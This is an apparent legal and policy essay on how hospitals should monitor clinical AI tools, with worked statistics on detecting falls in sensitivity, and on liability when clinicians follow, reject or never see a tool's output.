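Accredited hospitals routinely review everyone who holds privileges, a process called ongoing professional practice evaluation. Under the Joint Commission's (2023) standard, each department chooses the data to collect and the medical staff approves the choice. The hospital uses the results to decide whether to continue, limit or revoke privileges. A surgical department might track infections and unplanned second operations, for example. If the figures raise a question about a surgeon, colleagues can begin the closer, focused evaluation also used for new privileges. Both standards have had new numbers since January 2026, but the Joint Commission told hospitals in *Accreditation 360* (2025) that its expectations had not changed.

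Hospitals set the interval between reviews of doctors in their own policies and do not always keep to it. Vargas describes hospitals that should have reviewed doctors twice a year but did so only at reappointment, every two years. Others relied on a department chief's opinion or collected the same data for every specialty, such as length of stay and completion of records. Length of stay is almost useless for judging whether a radiologist reads scans correctly.

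A hospital could easily repeat these mistakes with software. A program's uptime is easy to measure, but it has little to do with whether the program's answers are right. To follow the model used for doctors, the department using the tool would choose relevant measures before the tool went live, and the hospital would set limits for them and decide how often to review them. A result outside those limits would start a focused review, in which radiologists might reread a batch of recent scans. According to the Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)*, the review of doctors extends to a hospital's clinics, physician offices and freestanding emergency centers, so the monitoring of a tool should too.

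Software is easier to monitor than doctors in one respect, because it can record every input and output, but the hospital has to keep those records. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of chest X-ray tools, the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, and the researchers could not reanalyze part of the monitoring at one site. If a hospital with the same deletion schedule were sued two years after an injury, it would no longer have the raw data from that time.

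### What a hospital can measure

Changes in a tool's inputs usually give the earliest warning of a problem. A hospital can look for them by comparing the tool's current patients and data with those at the time of approval. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats this comparison as a formal test of whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain.

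Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organization, monitors the inputs of a model that selects chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 this monitoring detected a shift in the values of one blood test. Analysts reran the model with and without a correction for the shift. The shift seems to have had little effect because that test had little weight in the model, but a similar shift in a more important input could have changed patients' scores.

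Input monitoring can also miss a serious decline in a model's performance. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78 percent to below 70 percent, and none of the monitors that ran without data on true outcomes gave a reliable signal. This was a simulation, so it does not show how often the problem arises in hospitals. Still, a hospital that checks only a tool's inputs should not assume that the tool is accurate.

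A hospital can easily count a tool's outputs. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging tools that it built itself and runs more than 10,000 times a week. The weekly count for two of them fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, so the scans no longer reached the tool. In the other, a change to the computer systems had cut off a prostate tool, which Mayo retired because it already had an alternative.

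A third Mayo tool, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, failed more and more often during 2024. Each failure looked different until an annual review traced many of them to the large, thinly sliced images from new CT scanners. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes to finish the work when the tool failed and 19 minutes when it succeeded.

Mayo's experience is good evidence that simple checks catch real failures. It had been using tools since 2019 but only began monitoring them seriously in 2024. Before then, it often learned of missing results from radiologists' complaints. The experience is weaker evidence about accuracy, because counting how often a tool runs doesn't show whether its answers are right.

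To measure accuracy, a hospital has to compare the tool's answers with later findings, such as the radiologist's final report or a laboratory result. It should also calculate accuracy separately for groups such as children or dialysis patients, because a tool can be accurate on average and still perform badly for one group.

Clinicians' responses to a tool also help hospitals monitor it. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a professional guideline approved in 2026, says that practices should monitor performance and may track how often users override or modify a tool's results. If nurses dismiss 95 percent of a tool's alerts, the tool may be bad, or the nurses may have stopped reading them, and someone has to examine a sample of the dismissed alerts to find out. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes supplementing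 statistical monitoring with regular, blameless meetings to review errors and near misses, including those in which the tool's role is plausible but uncertain.

### Late outcomes, unchecked negatives and successful alerts

A hospital may wait a long time to learn whether a tool was right. A radiologist's report can arrive within the hour, but nobody can check a prediction of readmission within 30 days until the 30 days are over. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* also tested a monitor that received true outcomes for 300 patients a day. With no delay, the monitor raised an alarm soon after performance began to fall. With a one-week delay, the alarm came later, and the model continued to worsen in the meantime. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health care, the monitor raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

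Missed cases are harder to find than false alarms. Staff examine the patients a tool flags, so they soon discover which flags were wrong, but they may have no reason to look again at the others. This problem is manageable with triage software because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. If a program clears normal scans by itself, the hospital has to arrange a separate check. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the program called normal.

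Alerts can also change the outcome they predict. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics at once and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the hospital's records. Good responses to alerts therefore make the tool appear less accurate, and a hospital could switch it off even though it was helping patients. Recording what treatment followed each alert helps a little, because the hospital can then look at patients whose alerts nobody acted on. However, staff may have ignored those alerts because the patients looked well. Withholding some alerts at random would give more reliable evidence, but it would be hard to justify once there was reason to think the alerts saved lives.

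### Monitoring language-model tools

Hospitals cannot calculate a sensitivity for a note-drafting program, so they have to monitor it in other ways. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a system for monitoring an agent inside the health record. The team ran controlled experiments, scored answers against written criteria, collected feedback from clinicians, and tracked technical faults and costs. The paper argues that a hospital cannot rely on later audits and users' complaints to ensure quality. It also notes that little research on note-drafting software has measured quality. One project covered 8,527 visits and tracked documentation time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete.

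Complaints are a particularly poor way to discover omissions. A doctor will notice if a note says the wrong leg is in plaster, but may not notice if a fluent note leaves out a drug allergy. Comparing a random sample of notes with recordings of the visits would reveal omissions, but it would take some clinicians' time, and the hospital would need to have kept the recordings.

Hospitals also use one model for many tasks. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring the abilities those tasks share instead of monitoring every task separately. For example, discharge summaries, nursing handoffs and transfers all involve summarizing. If an update makes the model more likely to omit allergies, one test of summarizing could reveal a fault that affects all three. This would save work, but the hospital would still need some checks on each task, because an omission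 that is harmless in a billing summary could be fatal in a handoff.

### How long it takes to detect a fall in sensitivity

Suppose two hospitals use the same CT triage tool. It has a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, which means that it correctly leaves 90 percent of patients without the condition unflagged. The condition appears on 2 percent of scans. After a software update, the sensitivity falls to 70 percent. The number of true cases needed to detect the fall is approximately

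*n* = [*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₀ is the old sensitivity and *p*₁ the new one. The value *z*₁ = 1.645 gives a one-sided 5 percent test, so a hospital whose tool has not changed runs a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The value *z*₂ = 0.842 gives 80 percent power, so the test detects a real fall of this size four times out of five. With these numbers,

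*n* = [1.645√(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842√(0.70 × 0.30)]² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 42.1

or 43 true cases after rounding up. Because only 2 percent of scans show the condition, the hospital needs 43 ÷ 0.02 = 2,150 scans. It would conclude that sensitivity had fallen if the tool had flagged 32 or fewer of the 43 cases.

A hospital with 200 scans a month needs nearly eleven months to collect them, while one with 4,000 needs about sixteen days. By the time the test is ready, the tool has missed about six more cases at each hospital than it would have without the update (43 × 0.15 = 6.45), though the fault has lasted twenty times as long at the smaller one.

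These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the hospital knows the old sensitivity exactly and finds every true case, including those the tool missed. Detecting the same fall in a subgroup would take longer. If dialysis patients make up a tenth of the cases, it would take the large hospital more than five months and the small one about nine years.

Counting flags would be a poor substitute. Most flags are false alarms, so the fall in sensitivity reduces the share of scans flagged only from 11.5 to 11.2 percent. By the same formula, a hospital would need about 69,000 scans to detect that change. If no radiologist read the unflagged scans, finding the missed cases by sampling would also be difficult. About one unflagged scan in 295 would show the condition before the update and one in 148 after it, so a sample of a hundred would often contain no missed cases.

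### Control charts and sequential tests

The calculation above assumes one test at the end of the period. A hospital will want to check sooner, but repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If it tested each month's data separately at the 5 percent significance level, it would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing had changed.

Hospitals can monitor a deployed tool with a control chart. Staff plot a figure, such as the weekly number of runs, against a center line showing its usual value and limits on either side showing its ordinary variation. They investigate when a point falls outside the limits. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes this method, which came from manufacturing, as a search for "special-cause" variation, meaning a change that ordinary randomness does not explain. At Mayo, a point above the upper limit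 led staff to a new user who had been responding to the wrong tool's results, and the team revised its training materials.

Control charts detect sudden changes well, but a modest fall may leave every point inside the limits. Sequential tests combine evidence as it arrives. A common one, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, keeps a running score. For the CT tool, each missed case would add 0.69 to the score and each detected case would subtract 0.19, with a minimum score of zero. These changes are the natural logarithms of 0.30/0.15 and 0.70/0.85, which compare how likely each result is at 70 percent sensitivity and at 85 percent. The score tends to stay near zero at 85 percent sensitivity and to rise at 70 percent.

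The hospital investigates when the score passes a threshold chosen to keep false alarms acceptably rare. If the threshold were 3, five missed cases in a row would trigger an investigation. The small hospital would therefore detect a complete failure after about 250 scans, or five to six weeks, although a daily count of flags would reveal it much sooner.

The chest X-ray study used CUSUM charts, adjusted for patients' age and sex, to look for tools that reported a finding too often or too rarely. But the charts tracked the tools' outputs, so a fall in sensitivity like the one in the CT example could go unnoticed for a long time.

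### What reasonable care requires of each hospital

Courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a federal case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. A precaution is required when *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. State courts do not have to use the formula and juries rarely hear it, but it is useful for comparing the two hospitals.

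Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fall like this one has a 10 percent chance of happening each year and that each extra missed case costs patients $50,000 on average. The average reflects that a radiologist still reads every scan, so most patients suffer only a delay, while a few die or are disabled. If the fall happened in January, the large hospital would detect it in about sixteen days and prevent about 138 missed flags over the rest of the year. The expected benefit is 138 × 0.10 × $50,000, or about $690,000. The small hospital would detect the fall in late November and prevent fewer than one missed flag, for an expected benefit of about $4,000.

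On these figures, a monitoring program costing $100,000 a year is clearly required at the large hospital but not at the small one. The small hospital would benefit more if the fault would otherwise last for years, since each additional year would add about seven misses, but the benefit would still be modest.

That does not excuse the small hospital from monitoring. It sees only about four true cases a month, so comparing the radiologists' positive reports with the tool's flags might take an hour. It can also count the tool's runs every day, track changes to scanners and software versions, and investigate why the tool missed a case. These precautions cost so little that the hospital would have a duty to take them even on its own figures. It could also accept a 20 percent risk of a false alarm instead of 5 percent. The formula would then require only 21 true cases, which the hospital would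 collect in a little over five months.

The loss from each missed flag may also differ. The small hospital does about seven scans a day, so a triage tool may have almost no queue to reorder, and a missed flag may not delay any patient's scan. But if scans wait overnight for a radiologist unless the tool flags them, a missed flag could be disastrous. The most sensible precaution may then be to stop relying on the tool at night, whatever the monitoring shows.

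### Pooled registries

Small hospitals can collect cases faster by sharing data. If twenty hospitals that each do 200 scans a month pooled their results, they would detect the fall after the bad update in about sixteen days. By then, there would be about six extra misses across all twenty hospitals, instead of about six at each.

The American College of Radiology launched such a registry, Assess-AI, in late 2024. It covers at least a dozen uses of imaging AI, including detecting brain bleeds and clots in the lungs, according to the American College of Radiology (2026). Hospitals submit the tool's results and radiology reports with patients' identities removed. Language models extract the findings from the reports, and the registry calculates how often the tool's results match them. Hospitals receive monthly results for each algorithm, which they can compare with national figures. They can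 also investigate mismatches in their own records.

A tool can agree with the radiologist's report and still be wrong. Radiologists make mistakes, and one who has seen the tool's flag may repeat its error, which the registry would count as agreement. The language models also misread reports. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used nine of them to look for brain bleeds in the reports of 29,766 head CTs. The best two scored 0.78, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The registry may do better with different models and instructions, but a hospital should have someone read the reports behind any alarming result.

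Pooling works best when a fault affects every member, as a bad update does. If the fault came from a new scanner at one of the twenty hospitals, pooled sensitivity would fall only from 85 percent to about 84 percent, which would hide the problem. Comparing each hospital with the others would help, but the hospital with the new scanner would still have only four cases a month.

A registry should therefore supplement a hospital's own data, not replace it, as under the Joint Commission's rule for doctors. OR Manager, a trade publication, reports that the commission makes an exception in the rare situations where a hospital has no data of its own. A small hospital could rely on a registry for the tool's general accuracy but check its own scanners, connections and missed cases.

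A registry lowers the burden of monitoring, so under the Hand formula, small hospitals would find it harder to justify not using one. This option is still largely untested. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that only four health systems were fully live in Assess-AI, with dozens more arranging to join. A vendor could also pool its customers' results, though that raises the question of how far a hospital may leave monitoring to the vendor.

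### National surveys and *The T.J. Hooper*

The best figures on what hospitals actually do come from a survey that the American Hospital Association sends to every US hospital's chief executive, usually for the chief information officer to complete. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analyzed the 2024 answers of 2,253 non-federal acute care hospitals, a response rate of 51 percent. Among those using predictive models, 82 percent had evaluated at least a few for accuracy with data from their own hospital or health system, 74 percent had evaluated them for bias, and 79 percent had monitored or evaluated them after deployment. Fewer had done so for all or most of their models:

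| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Large hospitals did more monitoring than small ones, but the gap between independent hospitals and members of a system was much wider. A small hospital in a large system may be able to use the system's statisticians, so size alone is a poor guide to how much monitoring a hospital can do.

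The true rates may be lower. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that nonresponding hospitals were more often small, rural and independent. Both teams weighted the answers to correct for this, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences. The survey also did not measure the quality of testing, so a hospital that looked at one report a year could answer yes. In the 2024 survey, 18 percent of hospitals using these models did not know whether anyone had monitored them after deployment.

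Testing is becoming more common, and hospitals seem to concentrate it where the risk is higher. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported, from the 2023 survey, that hospitals predicting inpatients' risks were more likely to test their models locally than those using them for outpatient follow-up. But the figures cover only predictive models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI by 2025, more than double the share a year earlier, but did not measure whether they tested it.

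A hospital's lawyers could use these surveys to argue that common practice sets the standard. *Johnson* and *Essex* both compare a hospital with the average one, and about four in ten hospitals with predictive models do not report monitoring most of them. Among independent hospitals, the share is more than half. The lawyers could therefore argue that a jury should not find a small hospital negligent for failing to do monitoring that most similar hospitals also don't do.

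Judge Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the standard authority for the rule that following industry custom can still be negligent. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Hand held the tugs liable even though most tug owners did not supply radios. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. The Illinois Supreme Court took the same view of hospital custom in *Darling*.

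Hand also observed that there was no real custom about radios, since some tugs had them and others did not, so his remark about a whole calling went further than the case needed. Hospital practice is similarly mixed today. Because 58 percent of hospitals report that they monitor most of their predictive models, a patient's lawyer could argue that monitoring is already ordinary practice, without having to prove that the whole industry is careless.

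Courts defer to custom more in medicine than in shipping, and usually judge doctors by what other doctors do. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors negligent for not giving a young woman a simple pressure test for glaucoma, even though the profession did not routinely test patients under forty. Few courts have followed it. But courts defer because judges and juries know little about medicine, and that reason does not apply to noticing that a program has stopped receiving scans, which takes no medical judgment.

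In both *Hooper* and *Helling*, the missing precaution was cheap. Hand noted that a tug could get an adequate radio at small cost, and the glaucoma test was quick and harmless. The two cases therefore strongly support requiring every hospital to count a tool's runs and review its known misses, but they give much weaker support to a patient who argues that a hospital with 200 scans a month should have hired a statistician.

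## The duty to override an AI tool and the duty to heed it

Monitoring can show how often a tool is wrong, but staff must still decide whether to act on its output for a particular patient. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem in cases where a nurse thinks a doctor has made a mistake. Staying silent may leave the patient in danger, but a nurse who changes the treatment without the doctor's approval may be practicing medicine unlicensed.

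### Speaking up about a doctor's order

In *Thompson*, Pennsylvania's highest court followed *Darling* in requiring hospital staff to go to the hospital authorities if the attending physician does not act on a problem they report. Zappala wrote that a hospital is also liable if its staff fail to question an order that departs from standard medical practice and the patient is injured as a result.

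New York courts put more weight on following the doctor's orders. In June 1953, a pediatrician ordered that the premature twins Stephanie and Jane Toth receive six liters of oxygen a minute for twelve hours and four liters a minute after that. Over the next month, the nurses' notes recorded six liters ten times and never recorded four. Jane went blind, and Stephanie lost useful vision in one eye. The hospital argued that the babies had received no more oxygen than accepted practice allowed. Keating (1968), in *Toth v. Community Hospital*, called that argument immaterial and ordered a new trial. He reasoned that because following a doctor's orders normally protects a hospital from liability, a hospital cannot also claim that departing from them does not matter.

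A footnote in *Toth* makes an exception for orders that staff know to be "so clearly contraindicated by normal practice" that ordinary prudence requires them to ask about the order. New York Appellate Digest's *Question of Fact About Whether Order Given by Private Attending Physician* describes a later case in which evidence that a private doctor's order was of this kind kept a hospital in the lawsuit, even though the hospital's employee had only carried it out.

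The Supreme Court of Ohio considered the limits of a nurse's role in *Berdyck v. Shinde*, a case about preeclampsia, the condition Maria Pedroza had. A nurse at Magruder Memorial Hospital telephoned Dr. Shinde at four in the morning about a pregnant patient, but one of his experts testified that she gave him far too little information. He did not come in, and the patient had a seizure. Grady (1993) held that a nurse who disagrees with a doctor may not change the treatment but may have a duty to consult a supervisor or another doctor, and that expert witnesses would have to establish when that duty arises. One expert had testified that a prudent nurse would "override the physicians' orders", and Grady left the jury to decide whether that went beyond nursing. Shinde admitted negligence, but this did not excuse the hospital, because his failure and the nurse's could together have caused the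 injury.

By analogy, a nurse who sees a program recommend ten times the usual dose of a drug must question the recommendation. This should be easier than questioning a doctor, because a program has no authority over the nurse. For the same reason, if the nurse gave the drug on the program's advice alone, the hospital would lose its protection under *Toth*, since it could not point to a doctor's order in its defense.

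A nurse may also believe an alert that the doctor has dismissed. If most of the tool's alerts are false, the alert alone would rarely make the doctor's decision clearly wrong. But if the nurse's own examination also suggests sepsis, the nurse has the same duty to take the concern up the chain of command that a nurse without the software would have.

### Liability through the employee or directly

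Lawyers disagree about why a hospital is liable when a nurse stays silent about a doctor's mistake. Hardy argues in *When Doctrines Collide*, a 1986 law review article, that these cases belong under a hospital's ordinary liability for its employees. A nurse who notices the mistake and does not mention it has been careless, whereas a corporate negligence claim would require the court to find further fault in the hospital, and there may be none. Hardy would have experts testify on whether a prudent nurse would have spoken up. The dissenting judges in *Corey*, a Pennsylvania Superior Court case, supported the distinction. They quoted an earlier ruling that corporate negligence arises from an institution's own policies, actions or inaction, not from the acts of individual employees.

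Pennsylvania's cases have not separated the two. Zappala described the duty to speak up in an opinion about corporate negligence. In *Welsh v. Bulger*, the family's expert blamed nurses for not notifying hospital authorities that a baby was in distress. Judge Todd, dissenting in the Pennsylvania Superior Court's *Boring v. Conemaugh Memorial Hospital* (2000), cited *Welsh* as authority for letting a jury consider corporate negligence.

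The choice matters because proof that the hospital trained the nurse well could help it defend against a direct claim but not against one based on the nurse's carelessness.

Hardy's argument is convincing when a nurse has a supervisor to call and does not call. It does not work when a hospital gives its staff nobody to call about a faulty program, or forbids them to depart from the program's advice. The nurse may then have done everything possible, and the fault is in the hospital's rules. The argument also does not help when a contract radiologist ignores an alert, because the radiologist is not an employee. The patient would have to rely on apparent agency, a nondelegable duty or a direct claim against the hospital.

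### Four ways an output can lead to harm

An AI tool's output can contribute to an injury in four situations:

- **The clinician follows a wrong output.** A program finds no brain bleed, and the radiologist agrees although the scan shows one.
- **The clinician rejects a right output.** The program flags the bleed, but the radiologist decides that it is a false alarm.
- **The clinician never sees the output.** The flag goes to a workstation that nobody uses at night.
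- **The hospital tells the clinician to follow the output.** A written rule, or pressure from a department chief, leaves no real choice.

A hospital's duty in each situation must again be inferred by analogy, here from its duties to oversee its staff and to adopt adequate rules.

### Following a wrong output

People tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while the rest scored 85 percent. All 44 had taken a course that covered how to judge a model's output critically, so a hospital should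 not assume that such training will solve the problem.

Experience makes radiologists somewhat better at rejecting wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82 and 46 percent of the time, respectively.

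Explanations of the output may not help much either. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73 percent without AI and about 11 points lower when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model made no significant difference.

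The three experiments are good evidence that a qualified person can look at a wrong output and accept it, even after training and with an explanation on the screen. They don't show how often radiologists repeat a tool's mistakes at work, because all three contained far more wrong outputs than a hospital would tolerate and no patient's health was at stake.

The hospital would first owe its clinicians enough time to reach their own view. A radiologist with thirty seconds for each scan cannot properly check and correct the tool's output. Training should include examples of mistakes the tool has made at that hospital, which the hospital can collect through its monitoring.

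Clinicians also need error rates they can use. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz 2026), an article on English law, gives the example of a mammogram from a woman with no symptoms, in a population where 1 percent have breast cancer. The test detects 90 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 9 percent of healthy women. A positive result means only about a 9 percent chance of cancer, because healthy women so greatly outnumber those with the disease, but a doctor may think the chance is 90 percent. A hospital should therefore tell staff how many of every hundred alerts turn out to be right, since giving them only the tool's sensitivity would encourage the same mistake.

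A clinician who suspects that the output is wrong risks liability by following it just because other doctors do. Keating wrote in *Toth* that doctors must use their own best judgment and any superior knowledge they have, even where customary practice requires less.

### Rejecting a right output

Clinicians can also trust a tool too little. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely. About half said they trusted a brain bleed tool when it agreed with them, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Their skepticism was understandable, since fewer than one in five considered its false alarm rate acceptable. But a radiologist who believes the tool only when it agrees will get little help from it in catching bleeds they missed. The survey recorded attitudes,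 so the radiologists may change their minds more often in practice than their answers suggest.

Doctors in England have no general duty to follow AI recommendations, according to Berz. She proposes that such a duty could arise if regulators have approved the tool, an authoritative body has endorsed it for this use, it suits the patient, and the doctor can understand why it produced its output. A doctor who then rejected the advice would have to give a reason beyond mere unease, such as evidence that the tool performs badly for similar patients.

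This proposal is sensible, but the experiment with highlighted X-rays casts some doubt on its last condition, because clinicians who saw an explanation were hardly better at spotting bad advice. American courts could reach a similar result by treating a hospital's approval of a tool as evidence that a reasonable doctor would consider its output. The approval would be stronger evidence if the hospital had tested the tool on its own patients.

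The doctor needs authority to disagree with the tool and, when an error could be fatal, a quick way to get another opinion. Berz suggests automatic escalation to a human reviewer in emergencies and a standing panel for broader disputes. The LSU Law Center describes an existing procedure for questionable orders. The doctor on call reviews the order, or a backup does if the doctor on call wrote it. If the reviewer and the doctor who wrote the order cannot agree, an administrator may let the reviewer change the order, let it stand, or present the problem to the patient unless the order is clearly dangerous. A hospital could use the same on-call list when a radiologist rejects a program's flag. Asking the patient would rarely help, because few patients can judge between a radiologist and a program, and one with a suspected brain bleed may be unconscious.

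### How mock juries treat disagreement

A radiologist who wrongly overrides an AI tool may do worse in court than one who never had it. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested this in a study in *NEJM AI*. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality in a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions with different information about AI, including one that did not mention it.

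Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that when the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had not, 72.9 percent of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7 percent in the lung cancer case. Participants sided with the patient less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist or when they learned the AI's error rate. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study, says in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that even simple figures such as false positive rates can have a big influence on jurors. A hospital that never measures a tool's error rate leaves its doctors without useful evidence.

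Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the team's next study, in *Nature Health*, in which each of 282 participants read one of two versions of the brain bleed case. The radiologist read the scan either once, after the AI had flagged it, or twice, before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75 percent of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the scan was read once, compared with 53 percent when it was read twice.

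Both radiologists missed the bleed, so the second reading did not help the patient. A hospital could reduce its doctors' legal risk by requiring two readings without catching any more bleeds. A commentary in AJMC (2026) explains that the best way to test whether double reading makes radiologists more accurate is to have them read the same cases under different arrangements.

Jurors may also care whether the AI's advice was conventional. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, told 1,202 American adults about a doctor who consulted the hospital's usual AI system on a chemotherapy dose. The system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale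 from 1 to 7:

| AI's recommendation | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

The two ratings for nonstandard advice were statistically equivalent. A sample of 248 German doctors also gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. On this evidence, overriding the tool carries the most legal risk when it recommends what most doctors would do anyway. But even the lowest American rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so the risk should not be exaggerated.

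Participants in these studies read short written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another before they decide. The studies also asked about the doctor's conduct, not the hospital's. In Bernstein's cases, every patient had the condition, so participants did not see how many false alarms the same radiologist had correctly dismissed.

### Outputs that nobody sees

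A radiologist who never saw an alert did not decide to override it. In *Berdyck*, the closest precedent, nurses could observe the patient's symptoms but the doctor was not told enough about them. By analogy, a hospital that runs an alerting tool would have to decide who receives each kind of alert, how soon that person must respond, and who receives it next if there is no answer. The hospital may be vicariously liable if a nurse it employs ignores an alert, but it is directly at fault if it has set up the software to send alerts to a ward that closes at six.

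Silent trials raise a harder question because the hospital deliberately hides the program's output from the treating doctors. Suppose the program flags a bleed that the radiologist misses. The patient's lawyer will argue that the hospital had the warning in its own computers. The hospital can reply that it hid the outputs because nobody yet knew whether they were reliable, but that argument is weaker after six months of excellent results than in the first week. A hospital could reduce this risk by having a doctor outside the treating team review urgent flags during the trial, with authority to contact the ward.

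If a system prescribes by itself and doctors review its decisions only later, the hospital would have to give other people the power to stop it. A pharmacist should be able to hold a suspicious prescription, and there should be someone on duty at all times who can switch the system off.

### Orders to follow the tool

A hospital might require its staff to give antibiotics within an hour of every sepsis alert. Under *Edwards*, a nurse who follows such a rule is not at fault, but the hospital can be liable if it should have known that the rule was bad. A patient would have to show that the rule was inadequate and caused the injury, but not that any employee was careless.

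Doctors are in a more difficult position than nurses. Grady wrote in *Berdyck* that the law gives physicians the exclusive duty to diagnose patients and prescribe treatment. A doctor in Ohio who followed a program against their own judgment might therefore be liable along with the hospital. The American Medical Association is already lobbying for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*).

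Hospitals can also pressure doctors without a written rule. If the software requires a typed explanation when doctors reject its advice but lets them accept it with one click, tired doctors will tend to accept. Doctors will also tend to accept if a department chief counts overrides against them at their next review. Berz is right that doctors should record their reasons, but they should do so when they accept risky advice as well as when they reject it.

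A hospital that requires or strongly encourages staff to follow a tool would have to give them a written exception for patients whom the advice does not suit, and protect staff who use the exception in good faith. When several doctors report the same problem, someone has to be able to suspend the rule that day, without waiting for the committee that adopted it.

### The cost of overriding in 10,000 scans

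The CT triage tool in the monitoring example, with its original sensitivity of 85 percent and specificity of 90 percent, shows why a simple rule will not work. Suppose it examines 10,000 scans, of which 200 show the condition. Clinicians review every alert and, at rates invented for this example, dismiss 95 percent of the false ones and 20 percent of the true ones.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
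|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 170 | 980 | 1,150 |
| Alerts that clinicians dismiss | 34 | 931 | 965 |
| Alerts that clinicians act on | 136 | 49 | 185 |
| Scans with no alert | 30 | 8,820 | 8,850 |

The clinicians avoid 931 needless work-ups, such as further scans and specialist consultations, but lose 34 real cases.

A duty always to follow the tool would save those 34 patients but require all 931 work-ups. Some of these could harm patients as well as waste money, because a false flag could lead doctors to withhold a clot-dissolving drug from a stroke patient who needs it. The opposite mistake occurs in the *Nature Health* scenario, where, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a patient with a missed bleed received such a drug and it made the bleeding worse. If following the tool also meant treating every unflagged scan as normal, doctors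 would miss the other 30 cases.

A duty to always review the tool's output is no better. The clinicians in the example reviewed every alert and still lost 34 cases, and a two-second glance could satisfy the rule. Requiring a full reading of every scan would change nothing for triage software, since radiologists already read them all, and would defeat the purpose of a program meant to clear normal scans without a human reader.

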